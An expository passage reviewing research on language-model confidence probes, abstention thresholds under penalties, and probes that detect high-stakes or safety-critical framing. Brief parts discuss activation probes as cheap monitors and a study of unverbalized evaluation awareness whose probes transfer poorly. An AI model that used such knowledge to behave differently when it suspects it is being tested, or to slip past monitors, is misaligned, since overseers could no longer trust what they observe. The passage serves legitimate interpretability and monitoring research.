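The better check loses 0.12 at λ = 1, breaks even at λ = 5.8, and gains 0.105 at λ = 10. The other check loses 0.275 at λ = 10.

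Suppose 950 of 1,000 such answers are right. The better check flags 25 errors and 95 right answers, so 79% of the flagged answers are right. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so even flagged answers are worth giving. At λ = 10 the threshold rises to 91%, and the system should withhold them. The same principle applies in medicine. According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold.

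The check that withdraws half of the errors and half of the right answers flags 25 errors and 475 right answers. The flagged answers are 95% right, the same share as before the check, so a flag doesn't help identify errors. Withdrawing answers at random can help only when answering loses points on average, and in that case abstaining on every question is better and needs no check. More checking is therefore worthwhile only if the check flags a larger share of errors than of right answers.

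Higher stakes call for more checking of some answers and less of others. If the better check works equally well at every level of confidence, it is worth using at λ = 1 on answers with a 39% to 75% chance of being right, and at λ = 10 on answers with an 86% to 97% chance. An answer with a 60% chance is worth checking at the lower penalty, but at the higher one the system should decline it without checking.

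Doctors' decisions about tuberculosis show a similar shift. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe a South African study that gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and varied the probability of tuberculosis at random. For stable hospital patients, the clinicians' choices implied that testing made sense between probabilities of 8% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%. At a probability of 50%, a stable patient should have the test and an unstable one should start treatment at once. (The range moves down here, not up, because the costly mistake is failing to treat.)

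Higher stakes can also justify more effort when the threshold stays the same. For example, an answer might have a 70% chance of being right, with 1 point gained if it is right and 1 point lost if it is wrong. The better check would add 0.08 points before any deduction for running it, so it isn't worth doing if the deduction is 0.2. If the reward and penalty are both ten times larger and the deduction stays the same, the check adds 0.8 points and is well worth doing, although the threshold is still 0.5.

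A model can also revise an answer instead of withdrawing it. Correcting a wrong answer gains 1 + λ points, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses the same amount. A check that makes more answers wrong than it corrects therefore loses more points as the penalty λ rises.

### The pattern to look for

When only the penalty rises, a rational system's estimate for a given answer should stay stable until it does more work on that answer. Its threshold should rise towards λ/(1 + λ), and it should check more of its fairly confident answers if checking can separate errors from right answers.

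Moon derives a test of the first two parts that doesn't require access to the system's estimates. If a system's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, the share of questions it answers can't go up as the threshold rises, and it can't answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. Suppose it has three answers with estimates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. It should give all three at a penalty of λ = 1, the last two at λ = 3 and only the last at λ = 10. If it declines the 0.8 answer at λ = 3 but gives it at λ = 10, either its estimate has changed or it isn't applying the threshold consistently, though random variation could also cause a few reversals. Passing is weaker evidence, because a system that answers every question at every penalty also passes.

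## Internal signals that predict whether an answer is right

To study a model's estimate separately from its threshold, researchers usually use a correctness probe. On factual questions, probes can predict which answers will be right before the model starts answering, with AUROCs of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. They do worse on mathematics, and much of what they detect seems to be how strongly the model favours one answer rather than whether that answer is right.

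These results come from ordinary prompts that don't mention stakes, but we need to know what a signal measures under those prompts before we can interpret a change in it after a warning.

### Building a correctness probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built probes for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their procedure had five steps:

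1. Collect answers. They put tens of thousands of questions from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, to each model. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked its most probable token. The questions were open-ended because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.
2. Label the answers. They compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.
3. Record activations. They saved the residual-stream vector at the last token of the question, at every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth layer in the larger ones.
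4. Fit a classifier at each of those layers and keep the layer with the best AUROC. They used 10,000 questions for this choice and left them out of the later tests.
5. Test the probe on questions it has not seen, first from TriviaQA and then from other sets.

The classifier in step 4 was about as simple as a classifier can be. They averaged the activations for all the questions the model got right (μ_right), did the same for the questions it got wrong (μ_wrong), and took the difference:

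w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones. w is then (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question with the activation (4, 1) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the right answers. A question with the activation (2, −1) scores −1.1, which puts it on the side of the wrong ones. The scores aren't probabilities, but AUROC depends only on their order.

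AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. Training the probes on about 160 questions gave a usable direction, and training on 2,560 worked as well as using the full training set of 48,540.

### Testing probes on new subjects

A probe that does well on more trivia may have learned only which topics the model is bad at. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore tested the probes they had fitted to TriviaQA on five other datasets, without refitting them. Three contained factual questions: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic gold medal. The fourth contained simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth was GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics word problems.

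They compared the probes with verbal confidence, given from 0 to 100%, and with a classifier that used only the text of the question, converted into numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier was trained on the same right-or-wrong labels as the probe but had no access to the activations of the model whose accuracy it predicted. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

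| Test questions | Correctness probe | Question text only | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

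On TriviaQA itself, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. An AUROC of 0.8 on familiar questions is therefore poor evidence that a probe has detected anything about the model's own state, since a classifier can reach that score by learning which kinds of question the model tends to miss. The simulated estimator described earlier, which used only question difficulty, reached 0.83. This is a problem for research on stakes, because a probe that had learned only which kinds of question the model misses would keep its AUROC under any warning.

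The results on new subjects are better evidence. The text-only classifier got much worse on cities and fell to about chance or below on sums, while the probe still worked on both. So the activations contain information about the model's chance of success that carries over from trivia to other kinds of recall and isn't available from the wording of the question.

The probe wasn't always the better predictor. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it did slightly worse than the text-only classifier on questions about Olympic medals. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.84 on simple sums, compared with 0.91 for the model's verbal confidence.

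The choice of training questions also mattered a lot. When the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the smaller sets, most of the resulting directions were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. Some of those probes had evidently learned cues that predict success on only one kind of question. TriviaQA covers many topics, which probably explains why its direction worked best on other question sets.

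Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt pushed them to answer in a set format. Those questions had the lowest probe scores, lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong. The labels counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which would explain low scores but not why they were lower than those for other wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could also be interpreted as confidence.

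The extreme cases fit that interpretation. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. One of its high-scoring mistakes was to put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892, ten years late. However, a direction that measured only how famous a person is would produce a similar pattern. Fame is a good guide to whether a model knows a birth year, but it can't show that the answer for Milne is wrong.

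### Mathematics and longer reasoning

On GSM8K, the trivia probes were close to chance. Even the probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which transferred best overall, had an AUROC of 0.499. Training on more TriviaQA questions didn't help. But probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the activations do contain information about success on word problems that the direction for recalling facts doesn't capture.

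In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted their probes directly to mathematics and coding problems. They used logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to separate right from wrong answers instead of subtracting two averages. They searched the last few tokens of the prompt, as well as the layers, for the best place to read the activations. The probes for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average AUROC of 0.79 on three sets of mathematics problems.

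They then tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, with low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons. The model answered each problem five times, and they took its most common answer as final. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
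|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The model solved more problems with longer reasoning, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer from the 0.76 that the signal is still present at the high setting, but in a form that a linear probe can't separate well.

Their other results support this explanation less. They also had probes predict the share of attempts that would succeed on about 4,000 competition problems. The rank correlation between predicted and actual shares fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one for the linear probe, and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the nonlinear probe. On coding problems, the linear probe had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 as reasoning increased, and the nonlinear probe scored lower at every setting. The recovery to 0.76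 therefore appears in only one of three tests. It could partly be noise, especially as the model got only 8% of the problems wrong at that setting, which leaves few errors to rank.

A simpler explanation for the decline is timing. The probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. If the model then writes for a long time, more of what determines the result happens after that reading, because the model may fix a mistake or make a new one. A weaker early forecast doesn't mean that the model has less information about its answer when it gives one.

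This complicates any experiment on stakes. If a safety-critical warning makes a model reason for longer, a probe at the end of the prompt could get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the same reason it did at the high setting, even if the warning had no effect on the model's self-assessment. Researchers would need to compare prompts with and without the warning at similar lengths of reasoning, or probe the model again just before the final answer.

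The probe's AUROC also depends on the definition of success. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AUROC was 0.84 when the probe predicted whether a single answer was correct and 0.76 when it predicted whether the majority answer of five was correct. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.85. AUROCs from studies that define success differently aren't really comparable, even for similar models.

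Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether activations reflect how hard a problem is for people or for the model, using difficulty estimates for the competition problems based on the results of students who had sat the exams. Across the models they tested this way, probes predicted the students' difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, the first correlation barely changed as reasoning increased, while the second fell steadily. A probe for the model's own success still predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did at every setting, so it had picked up something specific to the model, although this signal was weaker and less stable than the one for human difficulty.

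### Accuracy or consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, investigated whether a confidence signal tracks a model's accuracy or its consistency. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

They used multiple-choice questions, which the models answered directly without any written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was a measure of how concentrated its probabilities were, wherever they were concentrated:

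consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

M is the number of options, and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Consistency ranges from 0, when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options, to 1, when it puts all of it on one option.

Suppose the question about Kazakhstan's capital has four options. If a model gives 97% to Astana and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gives the 97% to Almaty instead, its accuracy drops to 0.01 but its consistency is still 0.88. A signal that follows accuracy would therefore be very different in the two cases, while one that follows consistency would be the same.

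Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering. They put a linear probe on top of each model and trained it together with LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour by adding small matrices to its weights. Unlike fitting a probe to a fixed model, this also changes the activations. The trained models could no longer answer questions, so each had to predict the accuracy of its original version.

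The training questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and whole topics were held back for testing. Before training, the models' verbal confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-back topics. (The two figures differ in the method of measurement as well as in training, so the gap isn't purely an effect of training.)

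The pattern for individual questions was less encouraging. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy, the points formed a U. Confidence was high for questions the model reliably got right, lower for those it got right only some of the time, and high again for many it reliably got wrong. The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance level with four options, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

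On arithmetic, the pattern was reversed, and the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference seems to come from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-back arithmetic closely resembled the training arithmetic, whereas ophthalmology, for example, isn't much like other branches of medicine.

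Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing every model on every dataset. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. In models trained on science or medicine, confidence tracked consistency on every dataset. Confidence was also closer to consistency on test questions that were further from the nearest training questions.

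They describe the two signals as first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can read off how concentrated its own answers are for any question, and the models learned to do this early in training. Knowing that it is good at one kind of sum and bad at another is more like what an outside observer would learn from watching its results, and it applies only to similar questions. The text-only classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is such an observer, and it also did well on familiar questions and badly on new ones.

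The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model is about to compute its probabilities, so it might simply have been reading the final output. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe in the middle of the network. The consistency signal remained there, but the accuracy signal largely disappeared, so the probe's position doesn't fully explain the preference for consistency.

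Consistency is still a useful signal in a model that is usually right. Most answers that such a model strongly favours are correct, so the signal can have an AUROC far above chance. But it misses errors that the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a model can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one. Their evidence comes from fairly small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that works through a problem has more opportunities to find a contradiction.

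This distinction matters for stakes because a warning might change how concentrated a model's answers are. If "This is safety-critical" made a model favour its first choice more strongly, a consistency signal would rise whether that choice was Astana or Almaty. The average signal would then change with the stakes, but not because the model had become more accurate.

### How much of the signal is output confidence

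If a probe mostly measures how concentrated the model's answers are, it may add little information beyond output confidence, which is much easier to obtain. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence.

Carmichael ran models over Wikipedia text and used probes to predict the loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Because the task was next-token prediction rather than question answering, a confident error here means that the model gave a high probability to one token and the text had another.

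The analysis controlled for the highest probability in the model's output at that point and for the norm (length) of the activation vector. Carmichael ranked all the variables, removed from both the probe's score and the loss whatever the two controls could predict, and then correlated what remained. In effect, the result shows whether the probe still gives higher scores to tokens with higher loss when the model is equally confident about all of them.

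Controlling for output confidence and the length of the vector reduced the rank correlation between probe and loss from 0.51 to 0.29 in the smallest version of GPT-2. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average (range 44% to 76%). More than half of what a typical probe found was therefore available from these two measures without a probe.

The remainder varied enormously between models:

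| Model | Correlation left after the controls |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 |

Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as too weak to count, because random and undertrained probes also produce values around that level. By this standard, the smallest Llama model has a usable signal beyond output confidence, but the two larger ones do not. Using nonlinear probes or other layers didn't change the result for the larger models.

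The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers trained every size on the same text with nearly the same procedure. The signal ended near 0.10 in all three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in six other configurations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model with that 24-layer, 16-head design, the signal fell from 0.31 early in training to 0.11 by the end, while the model kept getting better at predicting text.

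The title's claim about architecture goes a little beyond this evidence. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, but only one keeps a strong signal, which suggests that training matters as well as design.

Some of the remaining correlation may also come from the output. When Carmichael added the entropy of the output as a third control, the correlation for GPT-2 fell from 0.29 to 0.21. In a separate, stricter test that also removed whatever a small neural network could learn from the last layer, it fell to 0.14. The middle of the network does seem to contain some information that is missing from the output, but much less than the raw correlation of 0.51 suggested.

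The 60% figure is for predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article, which is very different from knowing whether an answer is right. It doesn't transfer directly to correctness probes, but it is a reason to be careful with them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.80, and Carmichael found almost nothing beyond output confidence in the same model. Output confidence could also account for much of that 0.80, but only a test on the same questions would settle this.

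In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) made this kind of comparison for three open-weight models. They scored finished answers by the average log-probability of the tokens and, separately, by a probe on activations averaged over several tokens of the answer.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, log-probability | AUROC, activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Fanar 9B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
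| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fanar 9B | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.73 |

On ordinary trivia, the probe added little to output confidence. It added much more on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions. A model may give a popular falsehood a high probability because people repeat it so often, which makes output confidence a poor guide to accuracy. In these cases, the activations evidently contain more information about accuracy than the output probabilities do. But a probe fitted to such questions might also learn which kinds of misconception the model tends to repeat, which might not help on other subjects.

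Carmichael also tested whether probes fitted to Wikipedia text could flag wrong answers in question answering. With 20% of answers flagged, the probes found about one in eight of the errors that output confidence had missed. That figure means little by itself, because flagging 20% of answers at random would be expected to find about one in five of those errors.

### Interventions on accuracy and confidence

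The evidence so far consists of correlations between a signal and the answers. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) intervened in the models to test whether the parts that produce an answer also produce the confidence in it. Confidence could instead come from a separate part of the network that checks the answer or makes its own estimate.

The study covered eight models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 32 times, and a probe on its last layer was trained to predict the share of correct answers. For a question the model answered correctly 47% of the time, the probe's ideal output was 0.47.

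Their first method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers replace the tokens of the name with zeros, so the input no longer identifies the person. In the third, they zero out the name again but copy in the activation at one location from the normal run. If the right answer returns, that location carried the information needed to produce it.

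Teplica and colleagues tracked both the probability of the right answer, m, and the probe's confidence, p. If the same parts of the model drive both, then repairing one location should restore the same fraction of each:

(m_repaired − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) = (p_repaired − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

Suppose the damage cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2. If a repair brings the probability halfway back, to 0.5, the probe's confidence should also return halfway, to 0.5.

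On a sample of 100 factual questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases, and it nearly always did better than when the researchers shuffled the locations at random. The match wasn't perfect, since repairs generally affected the probe more than the answer.

The second method was to switch off a single attention or MLP layer by setting its output to zero. Layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to matter for the probe's confidence, and this link was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. It was weaker than in causal tracing, with a median of 33% of the variation explained. Switching off random groups of layers gave a similar result.

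Teplica and colleagues conclude that, at least for recalling facts, confidence may come mainly from the process of answering the question. They call this uncertainty introspection. On this account, confidence is a by-product of how the recall went, rather than the result of the model inspecting an answer it has already produced.

The evidence fits that account, but it also fits a probe that learned only the model's output confidence. The probe read the last layer, from which the model directly computes its output probabilities, so such a probe would respond to the same interventions as the answer does. Removing a whole layer can also damage a model's general language ability, which would worsen both measures for reasons unrelated to the question.

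Teplica and colleagues also excluded from the causal tracing questions on which the normal run gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, since there was hardly any correct recall to trace. The excluded questions include those the model gets confidently wrong, which matter most here. The researchers suggest that in some of these cases the probe may follow the path of the model's wrong answer.

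Teplica and colleagues damaged the name in the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?" and then restored the token "Google". The probe's confidence rose, but the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google", fell even lower than in the damaged run. They often saw this when the answer appeared in the question. This may be because the model has a mechanism to avoid copying words from the prompt, which suppresses the answer without affecting the confidence.

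If confidence comes from the answering process, a fault in that process can produce a wrong answer and high confidence together, with no independent check to catch the error. If confidence dropped after a warning but every answer stayed the same, that would also be harder to explain, because the warning would have to affect the signal through something other than the recall of the answer.

### Confident errors from misleading context

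Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the information in the prompt is false. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two public datasets in which each question comes with a passage containing the answer. They had a version of GPT-4.1 rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. Three models each answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

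To measure uncertainty, they used the logits at each token of the answer. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits, then:

uncertainty = K / Σ(a_k + 1)

Under the formula, higher logits mean lower uncertainty. In the paper's example, Qwen 2.5 7B is asked to name the president of the United States. With no passage, it answers "Joe Biden", which was right when the model was trained. With a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it gives that name instead. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.045 for the first answer and 0.033 for the second, based on the five logits the paper lists for each, so the model is more certain of the made-up name.

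The full experiment had the same result. Zhou and colleagues picked out the questions that a model got mostly right without a passage and mostly wrong with the false one. On these questions, uncertainty became lower and more tightly clustered with the false passage, though we might hope that a passage contradicting the model's usual answer would raise uncertainty or at least spread it out. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and weakest in Fanar 9B, where average uncertainty changed only modestly.

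Correct passages also lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had got wrong without help. Uncertainty was therefore low both when false passages led the models to wrong answers and when correct passages led them to right ones. It reflected how well the answer fitted the prompt, whether or not the prompt was accurate.

Adding the same amount to every logit would lower their measure without changing the model's probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. That isn't the explanation in the president example, where the gap between the two highest logits also widened, from 4.8 to 13.2. But the shifts in the full experiment may still differ in size from the changes in output confidence.

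It's also debatable how far the models were at fault. A person who read a convincing article containing a false claim would probably become more confident too, and for questions about recent events a model should rely on a good source over its training data. But a user can't tell from the signal whether the source was good.

These measurements used the model's output, and Zhou and colleagues report activation-probe results only for questions without the false passages. When a false passage is present, the activations might still contain some trace of the answer the model would have given without it, and a probe might be able to detect that trace. The consistency results from Yax and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because a false passage that makes a model favour one wrong answer would also make its answers more consistent.

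Even a system that applies the right threshold to its confidence can keep giving a wrong answer as the stakes rise. Suppose a false passage leads a model to name Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan with 97% confidence. This confidence exceeds the threshold λ/(1 + λ) for every penalty λ up to 32, so the model gives the wrong answer even at λ = 30. At λ = 33 it would abstain, but it would also abstain on every question where it had 97% confidence in a right answer.

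## How models register that the stakes are high

A model can only apply a stricter threshold when the stakes are high if it registers that they are. Simple probes can read this information from language models' activations, even in real conversations. But these probes detect a property of the prompt, and none of the studies below tested whether the same signal separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

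### Detecting high stakes in conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a monitor that uses little compute to pick out risky conversations for a slower check that uses more. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences.

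The researchers trained their probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. The model first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same domain and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages with uncertain ratings or ratings from 4 to 7.

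Individual words can indicate whether the stakes are high. A classifier that only counts words labels 88.9% of the training data correctly, using words like "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "delightful" and "whiskers" for low stakes. The researchers removed texts that depended too heavily on such words.

The probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. It gives every token a score and takes a weighted average:

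score = σ(Σ aₜ (v · hₜ))

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction for stakes, and aₜ is the weight on that token, which the probe also learns to set. A probe on the last token alone did consistently worse, probably because evidence for high stakes is often spread across the conversation.

The probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, including medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts about mental health. On new texts from GPT-4o, its AUROC was above 0.99. AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks high-stakes texts above low-stakes ones, not whether answers are correct. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on the outside datasets, which suggests that the probe detects more than individual words.

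McKenzie and colleagues also had language models classify the same texts. The probe did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needed roughly a millionth of the computation, because it uses activations that Llama has already calculated while writing its reply. The largest models did better than the probe. When the researchers set each method to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

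Some of the probe's errors show that it still relies partly on wording. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". It often flagged very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?" It also missed cases where the stakes depend on how someone is using the model. A request for a stock price looks routine, for example, but an error could be expensive if the model supplies live data to traders.

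This is good evidence that models represent stakes, but it can't show more than that. The high-stakes and low-stakes texts cover different subjects, so they may also differ in difficulty. The labels also describe the user's situation, and the researchers didn't mark any of Llama's replies as right or wrong.

### The same question under two framings

The experiment behind the safety-critical line in the Kazakhstan example avoids the first problem. Li and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair used the same school mathematics problem, once after the safety-critical line and once after the "Just a practice problem" line. They trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer to identify the framing from the last token of the prompt, using four fifths of the prompts for training and the rest for testing.

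This probe detects what the paper calls "perceived risk" and treats as one of six functional metacognitive states, meaning internal variables that affect how a model reasons. The other five are awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, effort, the expertise of the audience, and whether the task calls for a strict answer or open exploration. Each state has its own set of 200 prompt pairs.

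The table gives perceived-risk results for four Qwen3 models from Alibaba and one Llama model from Meta. The last column comes from a later test on SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions.

| Model | Best layer | First layer | SimpleQA, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
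| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

These figures are shares of prompts classified correctly, so chance is 0.5. In the Qwen family, accuracy at the best layer rises with model size and reaches 100% at 30 billion parameters.

The perfect scores for the two largest models are weaker evidence than they look. Every layer-by-layer figure for those models is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test used only seven prompts. Llama 4 Scout reached 100% at only one of the ten layers listed. A probe guessing at random would get all seven right about once in 128 tries. If the model's 48 layers were independent, the chance of at least one perfect score by luck would be roughly 31%. The result for the 30B model is much more reliable, since its figures are consistent with a test set of 80 prompts.

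Li and colleagues also compared the directions of the six probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The largest value in any model was 0.25, and the average was below 0.06. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent.

This shows that the six probes aren't all detecting the same thing. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. With 5,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.014. Probes that each detected a different sentence would probably also be nearly perpendicular, so the result doesn't show that any of the six directions represents a state of the model.

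### Wording or an inner state

In the 30B model, the probe for perceived risk is already 95% accurate at the first layer. By then, the model has performed only one attention step and one MLP step. The attention step can carry information from the phrase "safety-critical" directly to the last token, but the model has had almost no opportunity to work on the problem, let alone estimate its chance of solving it. The correctness signal that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found was still weak at this depth.

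Wording alone is also enough to distinguish the high-stakes prompts from the low-stakes ones. They use fixed framing lines, so a program that searched for "safety-critical" would classify them perfectly. Detecting wording therefore explains the probe's success at least as well as detecting risk does. The probe's improvement with model size doesn't favour either explanation, because larger models may be better at carrying information from the opening line to the last token.

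Li and colleagues say that early layers encode surface features of the task, while deeper layers encode more general states. By that standard, perceived risk in the 30B model looks like a surface feature. Audience expertise is a better candidate for a general state, because its probe improves from 64% at the first layer to 99% at layer 31.

Even if a probe detects high stakes in the early layers, later layers could still turn the wording into an inner state closer to a judgment about danger. Probes that were perfectly accurate at every layer would not reveal this change. To test for it, researchers would need prompts in which the danger changes but the wording barely does.

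Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a similar test on directions associated with emotions. In one example, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes between prompts. As the dose increases to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction becomes more active just before the model replies, while "calm" becomes less active. Because the wording is otherwise the same, the model must be using some knowledge of which doses are dangerous.

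This is evidence that models don't register danger only through telltale words. But the danger here is to the user. A model could answer a question about a huge overdose easily and correctly, since the advice to get emergency help is well known. The "afraid" direction could therefore be very active when an error is unlikely.

### The test on factual questions

Li and colleagues' main reply to the wording objection is that their probes transfer to new questions. They applied the probes trained on mathematics and general knowledge to SimpleQA without retraining. The probes' accuracy averaged 81% across all six states and the four Qwen models. They argue that a probe relying on shortcuts specific to mathematics problems would fail on factual questions.

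That argument counts against a shortcut based on the content of the questions but not one based on the framing, because the same framing lines also precede the SimpleQA questions. A detector of the word "safety-critical" would transfer perfectly. A stronger test would keep the questions the same and change the warning, for example to "A patient will be treated on the basis of your answer." It would also include harmless sentences that contain the word "safety-critical".

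The average also hides poor results for perceived risk. In the 30B model, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% on mathematics to 50%, or chance, on SimpleQA. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer in larger models mainly to probes from the first two layers. Another possibility is that the new questions shifted all the scores to the same side of the probe's cutoff. Accuracy would then be 50% even if the high-stakes prompts still scored higher than the low-stakes ones. An AUROC would show whether they did.

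The tests again appear to have been very small. The figures for the three smaller models are consistent with 32 prompts each, and the figures for the two larger models with only four each, so Llama 4 Scout's 25% could mean one correct classification out of four.

Researchers have found similar problems with evaluation awareness, another of the six states. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on four benchmarks. The four probes that were directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. One of these four reached 0.93 on one benchmark, so a good result on a single benchmark can be misleading.

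### Steering perceived risk

Steering could show that a model uses the risk direction even if wording is what activates it. Li and colleagues added a vector of length 1 in that direction while the model solved math problems, then subtracted it in a separate run. They measured the effect with a caution score, which counts disclaimers, suggestions to consult a professional, and words such as "carefully". The score also rises with response length and the use of headings.

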